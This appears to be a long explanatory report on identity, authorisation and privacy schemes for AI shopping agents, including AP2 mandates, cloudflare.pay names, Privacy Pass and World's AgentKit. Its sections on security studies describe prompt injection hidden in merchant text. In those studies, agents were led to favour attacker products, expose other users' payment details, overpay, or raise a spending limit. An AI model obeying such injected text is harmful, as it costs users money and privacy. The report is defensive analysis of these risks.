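The translation loses something in every row. AP2 has no standard rule for a shoe size, so the agent has to look up the codes of suitable shoes in advance. If a shop later adds a suitable pair under a new code, the agent can't buy it without asking the runner again. The price rule applies to the whole payment, including delivery, which may not be what the runner meant. The runner presumably wants the shoes to arrive by Friday, but the standard date rule only limits when the agent pays.

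Developers can define new rules, such as one for the delivery date. But a merchant or wallet provider must reject any mandate with a rule it doesn't recognise, so a delivery-date rule would work only with companies that had adopted it.

On Wednesday, a pair on the list drops to $109. The agent orders it, the shop signs the order, and this time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. It sends the shop both the open and the closed Checkout Mandate. The shop then checks that:

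- it trusts the signature on the open mandate
- the agent signed the closed mandate with the key named in the open one
- the hash matches the order
- the shop is on the runner's list, if there is one
- the basket contains exactly one acceptable pair and nothing else

The shop doesn't check the price limit in this case either, because the limit is in the Payment Mandate. Under AP2, agents should reveal only the details each company needs for its own checks. Hiding the limit also helps the runner get a good price, since a shop that knew it might charge $119.

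If the shop can't tell whether the order meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the runner back to approve the purchase directly.

### How the pieces fit together in a dispute

Both closed mandates contain the same hash of the shop's signed order, and each receipt contains a hash of the mandate it was issued for. In the delegated purchase, the closed mandates also contain hashes of the open ones. If the runner disputes the $109 charge, the card network can recalculate the hashes and trace the purchase from the runner's conditions to the payment. If anyone had changed the order or swapped in another mandate, the hashes would not match.

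The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, provides no standard way for the network to request the Checkout Mandate, which only the agent and the merchant can be expected to have. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how a network should use them to decide a dispute.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. A FIDO Alliance page describes it as one tamper-resistant record of the consumer's verified identity, the instructions they gave the agent and the transaction that followed. The consumer has to complete a biometric step, such as a fingerprint scan, before the agent can finish a purchase.

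Verifiable Intent differs from AP2 in that it puts the consumer's verified identity in the record and can also work with other protocols. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how intent is "created and shared" and Verifiable Intent defines how it is "proven". That distinction is less clear, because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence.

Like AP2, Verifiable Intent shows each company only the details that company needs. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* gives fraud checks and disputes as reasons to reveal more. A merchant could also use the record before a sale to decide whether to ask the customer for confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

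### OpenAI and Stripe's payment token

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched in September 2025, puts the limits in the payment. When a buyer confirms an order in ChatGPT, the payment company issues a token that works only at one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. For the trail shoes, the token might be limited to the shoe shop, $115 and one hour. The shop charges the token through its payment company and never handles the card number.

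This is much simpler for a shop than checking mandates, and it resembles Visa's limited card token. But the limits don't cover the product, so a $115 token would pay for size 41 as easily as size 43. The token also has no signature from the buyer. If the runner later complains about the size, the shop has to rely on its own order records and whatever OpenAI kept of the conversation.

| | Covers the product | Covers the amount | Covers the merchant | Covers the time |
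|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloudflare.pay name | No | No | No | No |
| AP2 mandates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and Stripe's token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who governs the standards

Google no longer controls AP2's future alone, because it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, on 28 April 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent at the same time.

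FIDO has given the work on purchases to its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Having both card networks involved helps, because a shop won't want to check one kind of mandate for Visa and another for Mastercard. But both companies also have their own agent schemes to protect. A second group works on how agents prove their authority more generally. Its first chairs came from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy chain CVS Health, according to the FIDO Alliance.

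AP2 is not yet a FIDO standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls Google's and Mastercard's contributions a foundation that the group will evaluate and develop further, and no finished specification appears to have been published by early December. Google's version 0.2 is therefore the version to build on for now, although FIDO may change it. OpenAI and Stripe initially maintained their own protocol, and FIDO's announcement names only the Google and Mastercard contributions as the starting point for its payments work.

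### Tests of what happens after signing

Researchers published at least five security studies of AP2 in 2026, but none tested a live shopping service that used it. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), Aviv, Gandh and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment. The studies therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often customers lose money.

Some problems involve valid mandates. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay simulated attackers who reused a mandate or redirected it to another shop. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of these attacks. They then added one check that tied each mandate to its task and merchant, and another that accepted each mandate only once. Together the checks stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds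 at 10,000 transactions a second.

The researchers wrote the weaker verifier themselves, and version 0.2 has since tied mandates to orders more tightly. But version 0.2 still relies partly on the agent's software not to use one open mandate for several orders. Wallet providers and payment processors "MAY" reject the extra orders but aren't required to.

In July, *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reported 14 flaws in version 0.2's sample code. They don't depend on which AI model the agent uses, so a better model wouldn't fix them. Louck established most of them by analysing the code and exploited one from start to finish. Flaws in sample code don't prove that the protocol's design is wrong, but developers often start from samples.

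### Tests of what happens before signing

The more basic problem is that the agent reads the shop's text before anyone signs anything. An attacker can put words in that text that change what the agent does, which is called prompt injection. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent this, so they use the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an agent built on version 0.1, asking it for outdoor basketball shoes in ten trials per condition. Instructions hidden in a product description put the attacker's product first in all ten trials. Without the attack, it never came first. A separate attack by a malicious user exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials. The study used one model and one shopping request, so the results are weak evidence about agents in general.

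In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on version 0.2's sample agent, with the attacks hidden in merchants' text:

| What the text made the agent do | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment details | 50 | 90% |
| Build a basket that didn't match the shop's listing | 50 | 56% |
| Choose a dearer product because of a false claim | 90 | 73.3% |

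The first two results come from the small Google model that the sample uses by default, and the third from its successor. All three come from the last of several rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. The first attack worked only 32% of the time in its first round, so these are the results of a persistent attacker. Google has accepted the report about payment details as a moderate-severity bug and is working on it.

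The third attack's success rate depended heavily on the model. Across 17 Google models, it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. It succeeded 41.1% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Agents can learn to doubt what a shop tells them, but a shop or bank checking a mandate can't tell from it how easily the agent could be fooled.

Louck and colleagues also tried Google's own consumer assistant. It recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when they pasted a misleading sentence into the chat, but the more expensive one in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page. The second result is more relevant because shopping agents get most of their information from web pages.

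### How much the limits help

AP2's plan to contain the damage works fairly well when somebody sets the limits. The sample agent in the main test had none set, so the researchers checked successful attacks from a further experiment against two of AP2's standard rules. A list of allowed payees blocked all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices.

The ceiling missed 597 baskets with an extra item because the total hadn't changed. A Checkout Mandate with a list of acceptable products should catch an extra item listed on its own line, but the researchers didn't test that rule.

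Limits help less if the attacker can influence them. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase needs a higher limit, so the agent drafts a mandate for up to $80 that doesn't restrict who gets paid. The user accepts the explanation and approves the mandate. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

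This attack also needed a careless software update that had weakened the agent's own checks. The researchers recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out any missing payee restriction, and reject a limit above the one the user gave. That seems a sensible place for the check, because a merchant's sales talk has no effect on ordinary code.

### Why a valid signature isn't enough

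No check on the signed documents will reveal that the agent was lied to if the purchase follows every rule. Suppose the shop sells two suitable pairs in size 42, one for $85 and one for $115, and both are on the runner's list. The shop's description falsely says the cheaper pair is no longer available, so the agent buys the other. The shop charges the price it displayed, the payment is under $120 and the signatures are all genuine.

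The runner might not notice even when present, because the trusted surface would show only the $115 pair being bought, not the $85 pair. The runner's signature proves approval of the purchase, but not that the agent had accurate information when suggesting it.

Louck and colleagues tested checks that compare the signed basket with the shop's listing. The checks approved all 68 baskets that this kind of attack had produced. The researchers then tried asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picked something more expensive than the cheapest match. This flagged all 68 baskets, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases in which the user hadn't set a budget, and none of the eight in which the user had.

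The researchers present a stated budget as the way to avoid needless interruptions. The runner stated one, and $115 is within it, so the rule would let this purchase through without a question. The limit keeps the runner from paying $190, but the shop's lie still costs the runner $30.

### Adding permission to a cloudflare.pay name

A shop could reasonably want both a cloudflare.pay name and a mandate. The name would help it recognise a regular customer and apply a discount or a ban, while the mandate would show what that customer has authorised this time. The two could be used together, though Cloudflare has not announced support for AP2.

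An open mandate contains the agent's public key, and Cloudflare wants each name to stand for a public key. If the mandate and the name used the same key, the shop could confirm that the agent with the runner's name is the one the runner authorised. Two keys with a signed link between them would be safer, because a thief who stole the key for web requests couldn't use it to approve purchases.

Cloudflare could also provide the trusted surface. The runner would log in to a Cloudflare account, review the conditions and approve them. The spending limits Cloudflare plans for its wallets all have close equivalents in AP2's Payment Mandate. Turning those private settings into a signed mandate would give the runner and the merchant evidence they could use in a dispute. Paying in stablecoins needn't be an obstacle, since AP2's sample code includes a delegated purchase that pays through x402.

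AP2 lets a user approve repeated payments up to a total budget, such as $10 for weather data at two cents a request. Somebody has to track the spending, and a company that runs the wallet is well placed to do that.

The obstacles are mostly organisational. Cloudflare's identity plans already involve the x402 Foundation and the IETF, and AP2 is now at FIDO. Google takes part in all three bodies, but that doesn't guarantee compatible results.

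Even a combined system wouldn't have saved the runner $30, because the name and the mandate mainly help the shop check the buyer. The runner would have the shop's signed order as evidence of the product and the price. But AP2 doesn't require that order to include the description that misled the agent, so the runner would need another record of the shop's page from that day.

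## Proof of a real person without a name

When the runner's agent buys shoes under AP2, the shop doesn't see the price limit because it doesn't need to. Some engineers would withhold the runner's name for the same reason. A weather-data company that gives everyone ten free requests, for example, only needs to know whether a visitor has used them up. The company could check this using a lasting name, but it could then also compare records with every other site where the agent had shown that name.

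Cloudflare has made this argument too. In October 2025, nine months before it announced cloudflare.pay, it wrote in *Anonymous credentials* (2025) that Web Bot Auth should identify platforms, and that extending it to their individual users would create an "unacceptable privacy risk". It proposed anonymous credentials instead, which could show that an agent has requests left without revealing whose agent it is.

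### Signing a token without seeing it

Privacy Pass is the best-established system of this kind. Mozilla (2026) traces it to 2018, when it spared users of the Tor anonymity network from solving repeated Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. Someone who solved one CAPTCHA received tokens and could use one at the next site instead of solving another. By April 2026, Cloudflare was handling billions of tokens a day, mostly for services that hide people's IP addresses.

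A site must be able to check that a token is genuine, but nobody should be able to link it to the person who received it. Privacy Pass can do this with a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a token without seeing it.

For an example with small numbers, suppose everyone divides each result by 33 and keeps only the remainder. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which should give back the original number.

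1. The agent picks a random number, 5, as its token and a second number, 2, to disguise it.
2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7 after division by 33, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and sends back the remainder, 28.
4. The agent divides 28 by 2 to remove the disguise. The result, 14, is the issuer's signature on 5.
5. The agent shows 5 and 14 to a site. The site cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

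The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the site saw only 5 and 14. They couldn't link the two pairs by comparing records, because a different token with a different disguise could also have produced the 7. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, so nobody can work out the secret power from the public one.

### Ten free requests

Suppose the weather-data company allows each customer of an agent service ten free requests a month. In Cloudflare's version of Privacy Pass for agents, the operator makes sure that nobody gets too many tokens:

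1. The runner logs in to the operator, which confirms that the runner hasn't collected this month's tokens.
2. The agent makes ten random tokens and disguises them, and the issuer signs them all.
3. The agent removes the disguises and sends one token with each request to the weather company.
4. The company checks the signature and looks for the token in its list of spent ones. If the token isn't there, the company adds it to the list and supplies the data.
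5. If the agent sends the same token again, the company finds it on the list and refuses the request.

After ten requests, the agent has to pay or wait until next month. The company can't tell whether the ten requests came from one person or from ten. It also doesn't need the person running the agent to have an account, which a Hashed User ID would require.

The company has to trust the operator to count honestly. An operator that let customers collect too many tokens would risk its reputation, because the issuer could stop working with it.

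Simple tokens have other drawbacks. The ten tokens aren't tied to one site, so an agent that uses three on weather data has only seven left for a news site. The weather company also can't cancel tokens, so if the agent starts attacking its site after two requests, the company can block those requests, but the agent keeps its other eight tokens.

Cloudflare is helping to develop two replacements. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the issuer supplies one credential, and the agent derives ten single-use tokens from it for each site. In Cloudflare's tests, the server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential good for 1,000 uses and 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 tokens of a fast single-use type. But checking each use took longer with ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds instead of 0.057.

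An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a counter. The agent starts with ten credits and proves with each request that it has enough left. The site then sends back a new credential with a lower balance. The site can deduct extra credits for suspicious requests, or cut the agent off by not sending a new credential.

The site must never see the balance. If one request showed eight credits and the next showed seven, the site could guess that both came from the same agent. It could also give one visitor an unusual balance and watch for it later.

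The agent therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The agent proves that it can write its hidden balance in binary. For example, it would write ten credits as 8 + 0 + 2 + 0. A negative balance can't be written that way, so the proof shows that the agent hasn't overspent.

| | Privacy Pass tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
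| What the agent receives | Ten single-use tokens | One credential with ten uses per site | One credential with ten credits |
| Ten requests at once | Yes | Yes | No, each must finish before the next |
| Site can cut off an abuser | No | Not by itself | Yes |

Both new designs also require the issuer and the site to share a secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only at sites behind Cloudflare, unless developers adopt a version whose credentials anyone can check, which takes more computing resources.

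None of these designs can hide what the agent reveals in other ways. Cloudflare warns that sites can still connect visits through IP addresses, cookies, accounts or timing. The operator of a remote agent runs the browser, so it can see where the agent goes. The runner's agent could browse six shops anonymously, but the shop that got the order would still need a name and address.

### Cloudflare's work with browser makers

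In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would develop Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the online-shop platform Shopify, and submit them for standardisation. The announcement covers the Firefox, Chrome and Edge browsers, but doesn't mention Apple, which makes Safari.

Mozilla's design relies on a site that already knows the runner to vouch for them. A VPN company, for example, could give each paying subscriber's browser a batch of tokens called endorsements. When the runner visits the weather company, the browser swaps an endorsement for a credential. Much as with ACT, the weather company can then adjust the credential, raising the runner's allowance for good behaviour and lowering it for abuse.

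The weather company shouldn't learn which site vouched for the runner, since an endorsement from a dating site would reveal something private. The browser therefore proves only that the endorsement came from one of the sites the company trusts. But because the company can't tell which one, it has to give every new visitor the same starting allowance. If one site checks phone numbers and another checks only email addresses, the company can safely give new visitors only the allowance it would give someone with a verified email address.

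PACT would work for agents in two ways. An agent could carry its user's credentials, so that the user's allowance is cut if the agent misbehaves. Or an operator could vouch for its own agents, and each site would decide whether to trust that operator.

Cloudflare says in the announcement that PACT will let a browser prove "that a human is in the loop", but in Mozilla's design, an operator's endorsement doesn't show that a human is involved. PACT would make posing as many customers more expensive, but it wouldn't guarantee one allowance per person, because someone with a VPN subscription and two phone numbers could presumably collect several endorsements. In June, Mozilla said many details still needed work and that the whole system needed a thorough security and privacy analysis.

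Cloudflare is backing both a named and an unnamed way for agents to gain a site's trust. Some of the same people work on both. Thibault Meunier co-writes the Web Bot Auth draft and worked on the October post about anonymous credentials, and Mozilla credits him with contributing to the ideas behind PACT. The two approaches can coexist if an agent uses an anonymous credential to browse and a name when it wants a lasting relationship with a merchant. But an anonymous credential wouldn't satisfy a merchant that insisted on a name.

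### One person behind many agents

A merchant that offers one free trial per person needs stronger proof than PACT would give. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a way to provide it. An issuer, perhaps a government, would give each person at most one credential. The holder would appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so services couldn't match their records even with the issuer's help.

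World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already offers something similar. Its World ID shows that someone is a unique person, and its AgentKit toolkit lets people delegate that ID to AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained reported that World expanded access to AgentKit in June.

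Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains how it works at Exa, a search service that agents can pay through x402:

1. The runner verifies their identity in World's app and registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain.
2. The agent sends Exa a search without an account. Exa replies with code 402, a price and a challenge for the agent to sign.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's secret key.
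4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, where it finds an anonymous identifier for the person behind it.
5. If that person has free requests left, Exa answers the search. Otherwise, the agent has to pay in USDC.

Each person gets 100 free searches a month and another 100 requests for web page contents. All of a person's agents share those allowances, so somebody with 41 agents gets no more than somebody with one. This solves Papper's free-trial problem without giving Exa the person's name. A site can also offer verified people a discount or unlimited free access, according to a copy of World's instructions on SkillsMP.

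Like a cloudflare.pay name, an AgentKit proof doesn't show what the person allowed the agent to do. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to verify that a human approved certain actions.

### What enrolment costs in privacy

For its strongest check, World photographs a person's irises with a device called an Orb. People can't change their irises the way they can change a leaked password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to temporarily stop collecting iris data in Spain. Companies that accept World ID choose which level of verification to require, so the runner may not need an iris scan everywhere.

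AgentBook has a less obvious privacy risk. Exa finds the same identifier for every wallet a person has registered, and uses it to make that person's agents share an allowance. Any other site that looked up those wallets in the same register should find it too. A search service and a pharmacy could then match their records, even if the person used a different wallet for each.

AgentKit, as Exa describes it, therefore hides the runner's name but gives sites a lasting pseudonym, which protects privacy less than what Adler and colleagues proposed. If the runner gives one merchant a name and address, that merchant can link them to the pseudonym, and other sites can too if the merchant shares what it knows.

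### How private a cloudflare.pay pseudonym would be

Suppose the runner takes the pseudonymous option that Roberts mentions and reserves trailrunner77. The runner names two agents shoes.trailrunner77.cloudflare.pay and health.trailrunner77.cloudflare.pay. The first buys trail shoes, and the second buys a publisher's articles about a medical condition. The shoe shop learns the runner's name and address from the order. If the shop and the publisher compare records, they can see that both agents belong to trailrunner77, and the publisher learns who read about the condition.

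Separate agent names don't keep the runner's activities apart, because both names contain the account's handle. That shared handle helps merchants stop repeated free trials, but it also makes the names bad for privacy.

Leaving the name off would help only at publishers that accept unnamed agents. Even there, payments might reveal the runner if both agents paid from the same visible wallet address. A second Cloudflare account would provide a separate handle.

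Because owners can't change a handle themselves, one merchant's disclosure could expose years of purchases. An ordinary username at a single shop carries less risk because its owner can choose a different one at other shops.

The pseudonym wouldn't hide the runner from Cloudflare, because Cloudflare knows which account owns each handle. It can also see which pages an agent requests at sites that use its network. If the shoe shop and the publisher were both customers, Cloudflare could connect the runner's visits without their help. At other sites it would learn less, perhaps only that a site had fetched the agent's public key. Whoever keeps the wallet's records would also know whom the runner had paid. Papper doesn't say how long Cloudflare would keep this information or how it might use it.

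| | One site can link repeat visits | Different sites can link visits |
|---|---|---|
| cloudflare.pay pseudonym | Yes | Yes |
| AgentKit proof | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Privacy Pass token | Not from the token | Not from the token |

Cloudflare could reduce the problem by giving an agent a different pseudonym at each merchant, much as it could give an account a different Hashed User ID at each site. Whoever runs the agent could then no longer carry a good reputation from one merchant to another, which is one attraction of a lasting pseudonym. Cloudflare has not announced such an option.

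A cloudflare.pay handle may belong to a company or a person, and a company has much less to lose from a lasting name. Lee and Elmore argue that if bot operators "have nothing to hide", declaring who they are should make access easier. That is reasonable for a company sending millions of requests, but not for someone reading about an illness. Cloudflare drew the same distinction in April, writing that platforms often have low expectations of privacy and that ordinary users rightly expect more.

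### Borrowed proofs

People can lend or sell anonymous proofs. AgentKit depends on a kind of lending, because the runner delegates a World ID to software. Exa can't tell from the proof whether the agent works for the runner or for someone who paid the runner to register it.

Defenders of proof of personhood can reply that it still makes abuse more expensive. Someone who wants 41 trials needs 41 people to take part, and each of them gives up their own trial. Whether this deters abuse depends on what people charge to rent out their proof. If a trial is worth $5 and they charge $2, an abuser can spend $80 on 40 extra trials worth $200. If they charge $6, the abuser loses money. Proof of personhood therefore protects small perks better than valuable ones.

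### Harder redress

Anonymity also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Cloudflare describes a "trilemma" in which a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three at once. It says no widely deployed system makes the same actor both anonymous and accountable.

A merchant can limit its losses on small purchases by asking for payment in advance and cutting off credentials after abuse. Anonymous credentials are unsuitable for sales on credit.

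Honest users may also find it harder to complain. If a site wrongly treats the runner's agent as suspicious and reduces its credits, the runner may have to reveal which visits were theirs to get the site to correct the decision.

### From optional to compulsory

Cloudflare concedes that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A site might first ask for proof that a visitor solved a puzzle and later demand proof of an approved device or a Google account. People with old phones or unusual software would then lose access.

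Cloudflare replies that sites already block VPNs and require logins, and that a request for proof is at least visible. A browser can show its user what a site requests and refuse excessive demands, whereas a site can fingerprint a visitor without telling them.

Some early uses of AgentKit are encouraging because people who don't take part lose only a perk. Exa lets unverified agents pay, and Browserbase gives them a standard browser rather than a better one. A site that refused everyone without a World ID would exclude most of the world's population, since Axios put World's number of users at about 17.9 million in April.

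Mozilla says that under PACT, people without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account. But it also says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Sites would then have good reason to drop CAPTCHAs and require an account or an endorsement.

Cloudflare's proposed test for any such system is whether people anywhere can build their own device and browser and still use the web. If approval from particular device makers became the only proof that worked, it says, "we should stop". But under both Cloudflare's and Mozilla's plans, sites choose whose proofs to accept. If enough sites accepted only Apple's and Google's, the web could fail Cloudflare's test without anyone intending it.

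## The case against identity issued by one company

Some critics accept that agents should have IDs but don't want Cloudflare to issue them. Others, including the AI company Perplexity, say an agent working for a user doesn't have to identify itself to a shop.

### One company in several roles

Cloudflare plans to name agents. It already checks their signatures and sells websites filters that act on the results. It is also building a wallet for agents to pay from and a gateway for sellers to charge them. InfoQ sees this reach as Cloudflare's main advantage. The company says its network operates in 337 cities and serves about one in five websites.

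An ID is useless to an agent until shops recognise it, and shops have little reason to recognise IDs that few agents carry. A company that deals with both sides can overcome this problem more easily than a newcomer, but it could also gain a great deal of influence over who can buy from whom.

Cloudflare is far from that position. Its share of one in five websites counts a personal blog as much as a large store, so it doesn't measure Cloudflare's share of online shopping. InfoQ also points out that Cloudflare is late, because Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, Circle and the card networks already offer ways for agents to pay. The critics worry about what happens if cloudflare.pay names catch on.

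### The problem of choosing a provider

InfoQ collected reactions from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter, eddythompson80, argued that programs have had identities for years, but only inside separate systems. For example, Amazon's cloud can give a program an identity, but an unrelated website won't accept it. Existing login standards could carry identities between companies, but the commenter thinks they are too complex for ordinary sites.

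The commenter blames a lack of agreement, not the technology. "Agreeing on the single IdP was the problem, there are like 40," they wrote, using the abbreviation for identity provider. If 1,000 shops each had to connect to 40 providers, they would need 40,000 connections in total, compared with 1,000 for a single provider. The commenter believes that Cloudflare has noticed the lack of an agreed provider, and that whoever fills that gap will have "a lot of power and control over the internet".

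If most data companies recognised customers by their cloudflare.pay names, Cloudflare could cut a firm's agents off from all those companies by reclaiming one handle. Under the August rules, it could reclaim a handle "for any reason".

The web can avoid 40,000 separate arrangements without relying on a single provider. With Web Bot Auth, a shop can fetch the key of an operator it has never dealt with. Card payments also work without a single issuer, because thousands of banks follow the same networks' rules. Shops still need a way to decide whom to trust to confirm who owns a key, and agreeing on that is harder.

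Another commenter complained that Cloudflare keeps putting itself in the middle of everything. Someone replied that when a company builds products for its own market and demand is clear, no further explanation is needed. That explains Cloudflare's interest in the role but gives nobody else a reason to want Cloudflare in it. A third commenter gave a more practical reason, which is that a team already running its agents on Cloudflare may as well take the wallet too. Cloudflare could become the main issuer through many small decisions like that, without forcing anyone.

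### Who gets on the list

Nemethi (2025) made a related criticism in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a year before cloudflare.pay. He called Cloudflare's programme for signed agents "gatekeeping in the broader web context", because operators have to apply to Cloudflare and meet its policy. They also need enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive entries and restores them when their traffic returns.

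The traffic rule could be awkward for a small developer. An agent may need to be on the list before shops let it in, and it may need to visit shops before it has enough traffic for the list.

Nemethi accepts that vetting makes the list more useful to shops, and he calls Web Bot Auth "the right primitive". He objects that the signatures work best inside Cloudflare's network, where one company checks them, sets the policy and supplies the analytics. He wanted a neutral way to find agents' keys, and protection against copied requests that doesn't depend on any one network.

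Some of this has since become more open. The IETF is now responsible for the signing draft, and a companion draft describes a format anyone could use to publish a list of agents. Visa and Mastercard run their own directories. But a small shop that uses Cloudflare's filter will probably still rely on Cloudflare's list, because finding and judging another one takes work.

### Cloudflare's replies

Papper offers some reassurance in the launch post, writing that showing a name will be "completely optional" for agents and that Cloudflare is "not trying to define a particular schema or other verification system". The names also build on Web Bot Auth, which any operator can use without a cloudflare.pay handle.

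The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because merchants will be able to require identification. If nearly all of them do, the agent's owner will have no real choice but to comply.

Cloudflare can influence how many merchants require agents to identify themselves. Its default settings for sites new to its network block agents on pages with ads, and a default that admitted only named agents would spread in the same way. Cloudflare hasn't proposed such a default. It also hasn't said whether a merchant that requires identification through its tools could accept names from other providers. Accepting those names would limit Cloudflare's power more than letting agents remain unidentified.

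Cloudflare's use of open drafts doesn't fully answer the critics. Anyone can run an email server because email's formats are open, but only Google can issue addresses that end in gmail.com. Similarly, Cloudflare can leave the signature format and the verification system to others and still control every name that ends in cloudflare.pay.

### Leaving with the same name

Suppose a firm buys weather data for a year as research.example.cloudflare.pay and then moves to a competitor's wallet. If the firm holds its own secret key, it can keep using it to sign requests, but it can't take the name. A weather company that filed its records under that name will treat the firm as a new customer and may withdraw its credit.

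The longer a firm uses a handle, the more it loses by leaving, so Cloudflare could raise its fees or change its terms with less risk of losing established customers. Mobile phone customers once had a similar reason to stay, because switching companies meant changing their numbers. Since 2003, US carriers have had to let customers take their numbers to a competitor.

Cloudflare could solve the problem by letting a firm use its own domain as its handle. It could also publish a signed notice under the old name that points to the new one, but it has announced neither.

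A drawback of portable names is that they can usually move to a new owner as well as a new provider. A fraudster could buy a name with a year of good payments behind it and use it to order on credit. Cloudflare's ban on transfers makes such sales harder, though a seller could presumably hand over the whole account. A portable system would need a way to tell merchants that a name has a new owner.

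### Names and credentials from elsewhere

A firm can already avoid cloudflare.pay by publishing its agent's public key under a domain it controls, such as research.firm.example. It can move the domain to another registrar and keep its history with merchants.

A domain doesn't make its owner completely independent. Registrars and registries can suspend it, and trademark owners can challenge it under published rules. An owner who forgets to renew may lose the name and its reputation to a stranger. Domains also cost money each year and take some technical skill to set up, so they suit a company better than the runner. An agent service could handle this for its customers, but if it gave them names under its own domain, they would depend on the service instead of Cloudflare.

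Naming registries for agents add a directory on top of domains. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has opened one based on a proposal called the Agent Name Service. The registry checks that whoever registers an agent controls the domain in the agent's name, and issues a certificate that others can verify. A shop can then confirm that the agent belongs to the domain and look up what the owner says the agent does. A shop can't tell from the registry whether the agent is honest or whether a particular customer sent it.

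ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, identifies agents without a company to issue the IDs. An agent's owner registers it on the blockchain and receives a token with a unique number. The token points to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. A second register collects feedback from those who have dealt with the agent, and a third records the results of outside checks.

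An ERC-8004 entry proves that whoever holds a certain secret key registered the agent. No company can take back the entry, but there is also no company to restore access if the owner loses the key. The entry is a token the owner can sell, which again lets a buyer take over a reputation someone else earned. Registration costs little more than a transaction fee, so somebody who wants 41 free trials can register 41 agents and have them leave one another good reviews.

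Skyfire, a start-up that builds payment systems for agents, instead checks who is behind each agent. It calls this "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. For example, when a verified firm's agent buys weather data, Skyfire gives it a short-lived signed token that identifies the firm, the agent and the seller. The weather company verifies the token with Skyfire's public key. If the company trusts Skyfire's checks, it learns more about the buyer than it would from a cloudflare.pay handle.

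Skyfire also combines identity with payments, so merchants that accepted only its tokens would be replacing one powerful issuer with another. It has published the token format, so other companies can issue compatible tokens.

| | What it proves | Can the owner take it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Key on the firm's own domain | The domain's owner listed the key | Yes, to another registrar |
| Agent naming registry | The agent belongs to the domain | The domain, yes; the registry entry may have to be made again |
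| ERC-8004 | The holder of a blockchain key registered the agent | Yes, and the owner can sell it |
| Skyfire credential | Skyfire has checked who is behind the agent | No, another issuer would have to check again |
| cloudflare.pay, as planned | The agent belongs to a Cloudflare account | No |

For a firm that buys data regularly, its own domain seems the best of these options. It is cheap and works with Web Bot Auth, and the firm probably has one already. Individuals have no equally good option. Most will use whatever name their agent service or wallet provides, so the risk of concentration is greater for them.

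### Perplexity's case for saying nothing

All of these schemes assume that an agent should identify itself. Perplexity disputed this when Amazon demanded that Perplexity's shopping agent do so.

The agent is the Assistant in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. It acts as the user, clicking the same links and buttons and filling in the same forms. As the technical blog Educated Guesswork explains, this lets people use AI on a site "whether the site wants them to or not". The runner could log in to a shop in Comet and tell the Assistant to order the shoes, and the shop would see the runner's own account and connection.

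Perplexity says such an agent differs from a crawler because it "has exactly the same permissions you have", in a statement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity accuses Amazon of denying people the right to have an assistant or employee act for them. If the runner asked a friend to log in and order the shoes, neither would think to tell the shop.

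The comparison works for one errand but less well for a product with many users. A careless friend might get one order wrong, but a flaw in Comet could affect everyone who uses it. The friend also takes instructions only from the runner. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant needs instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user.

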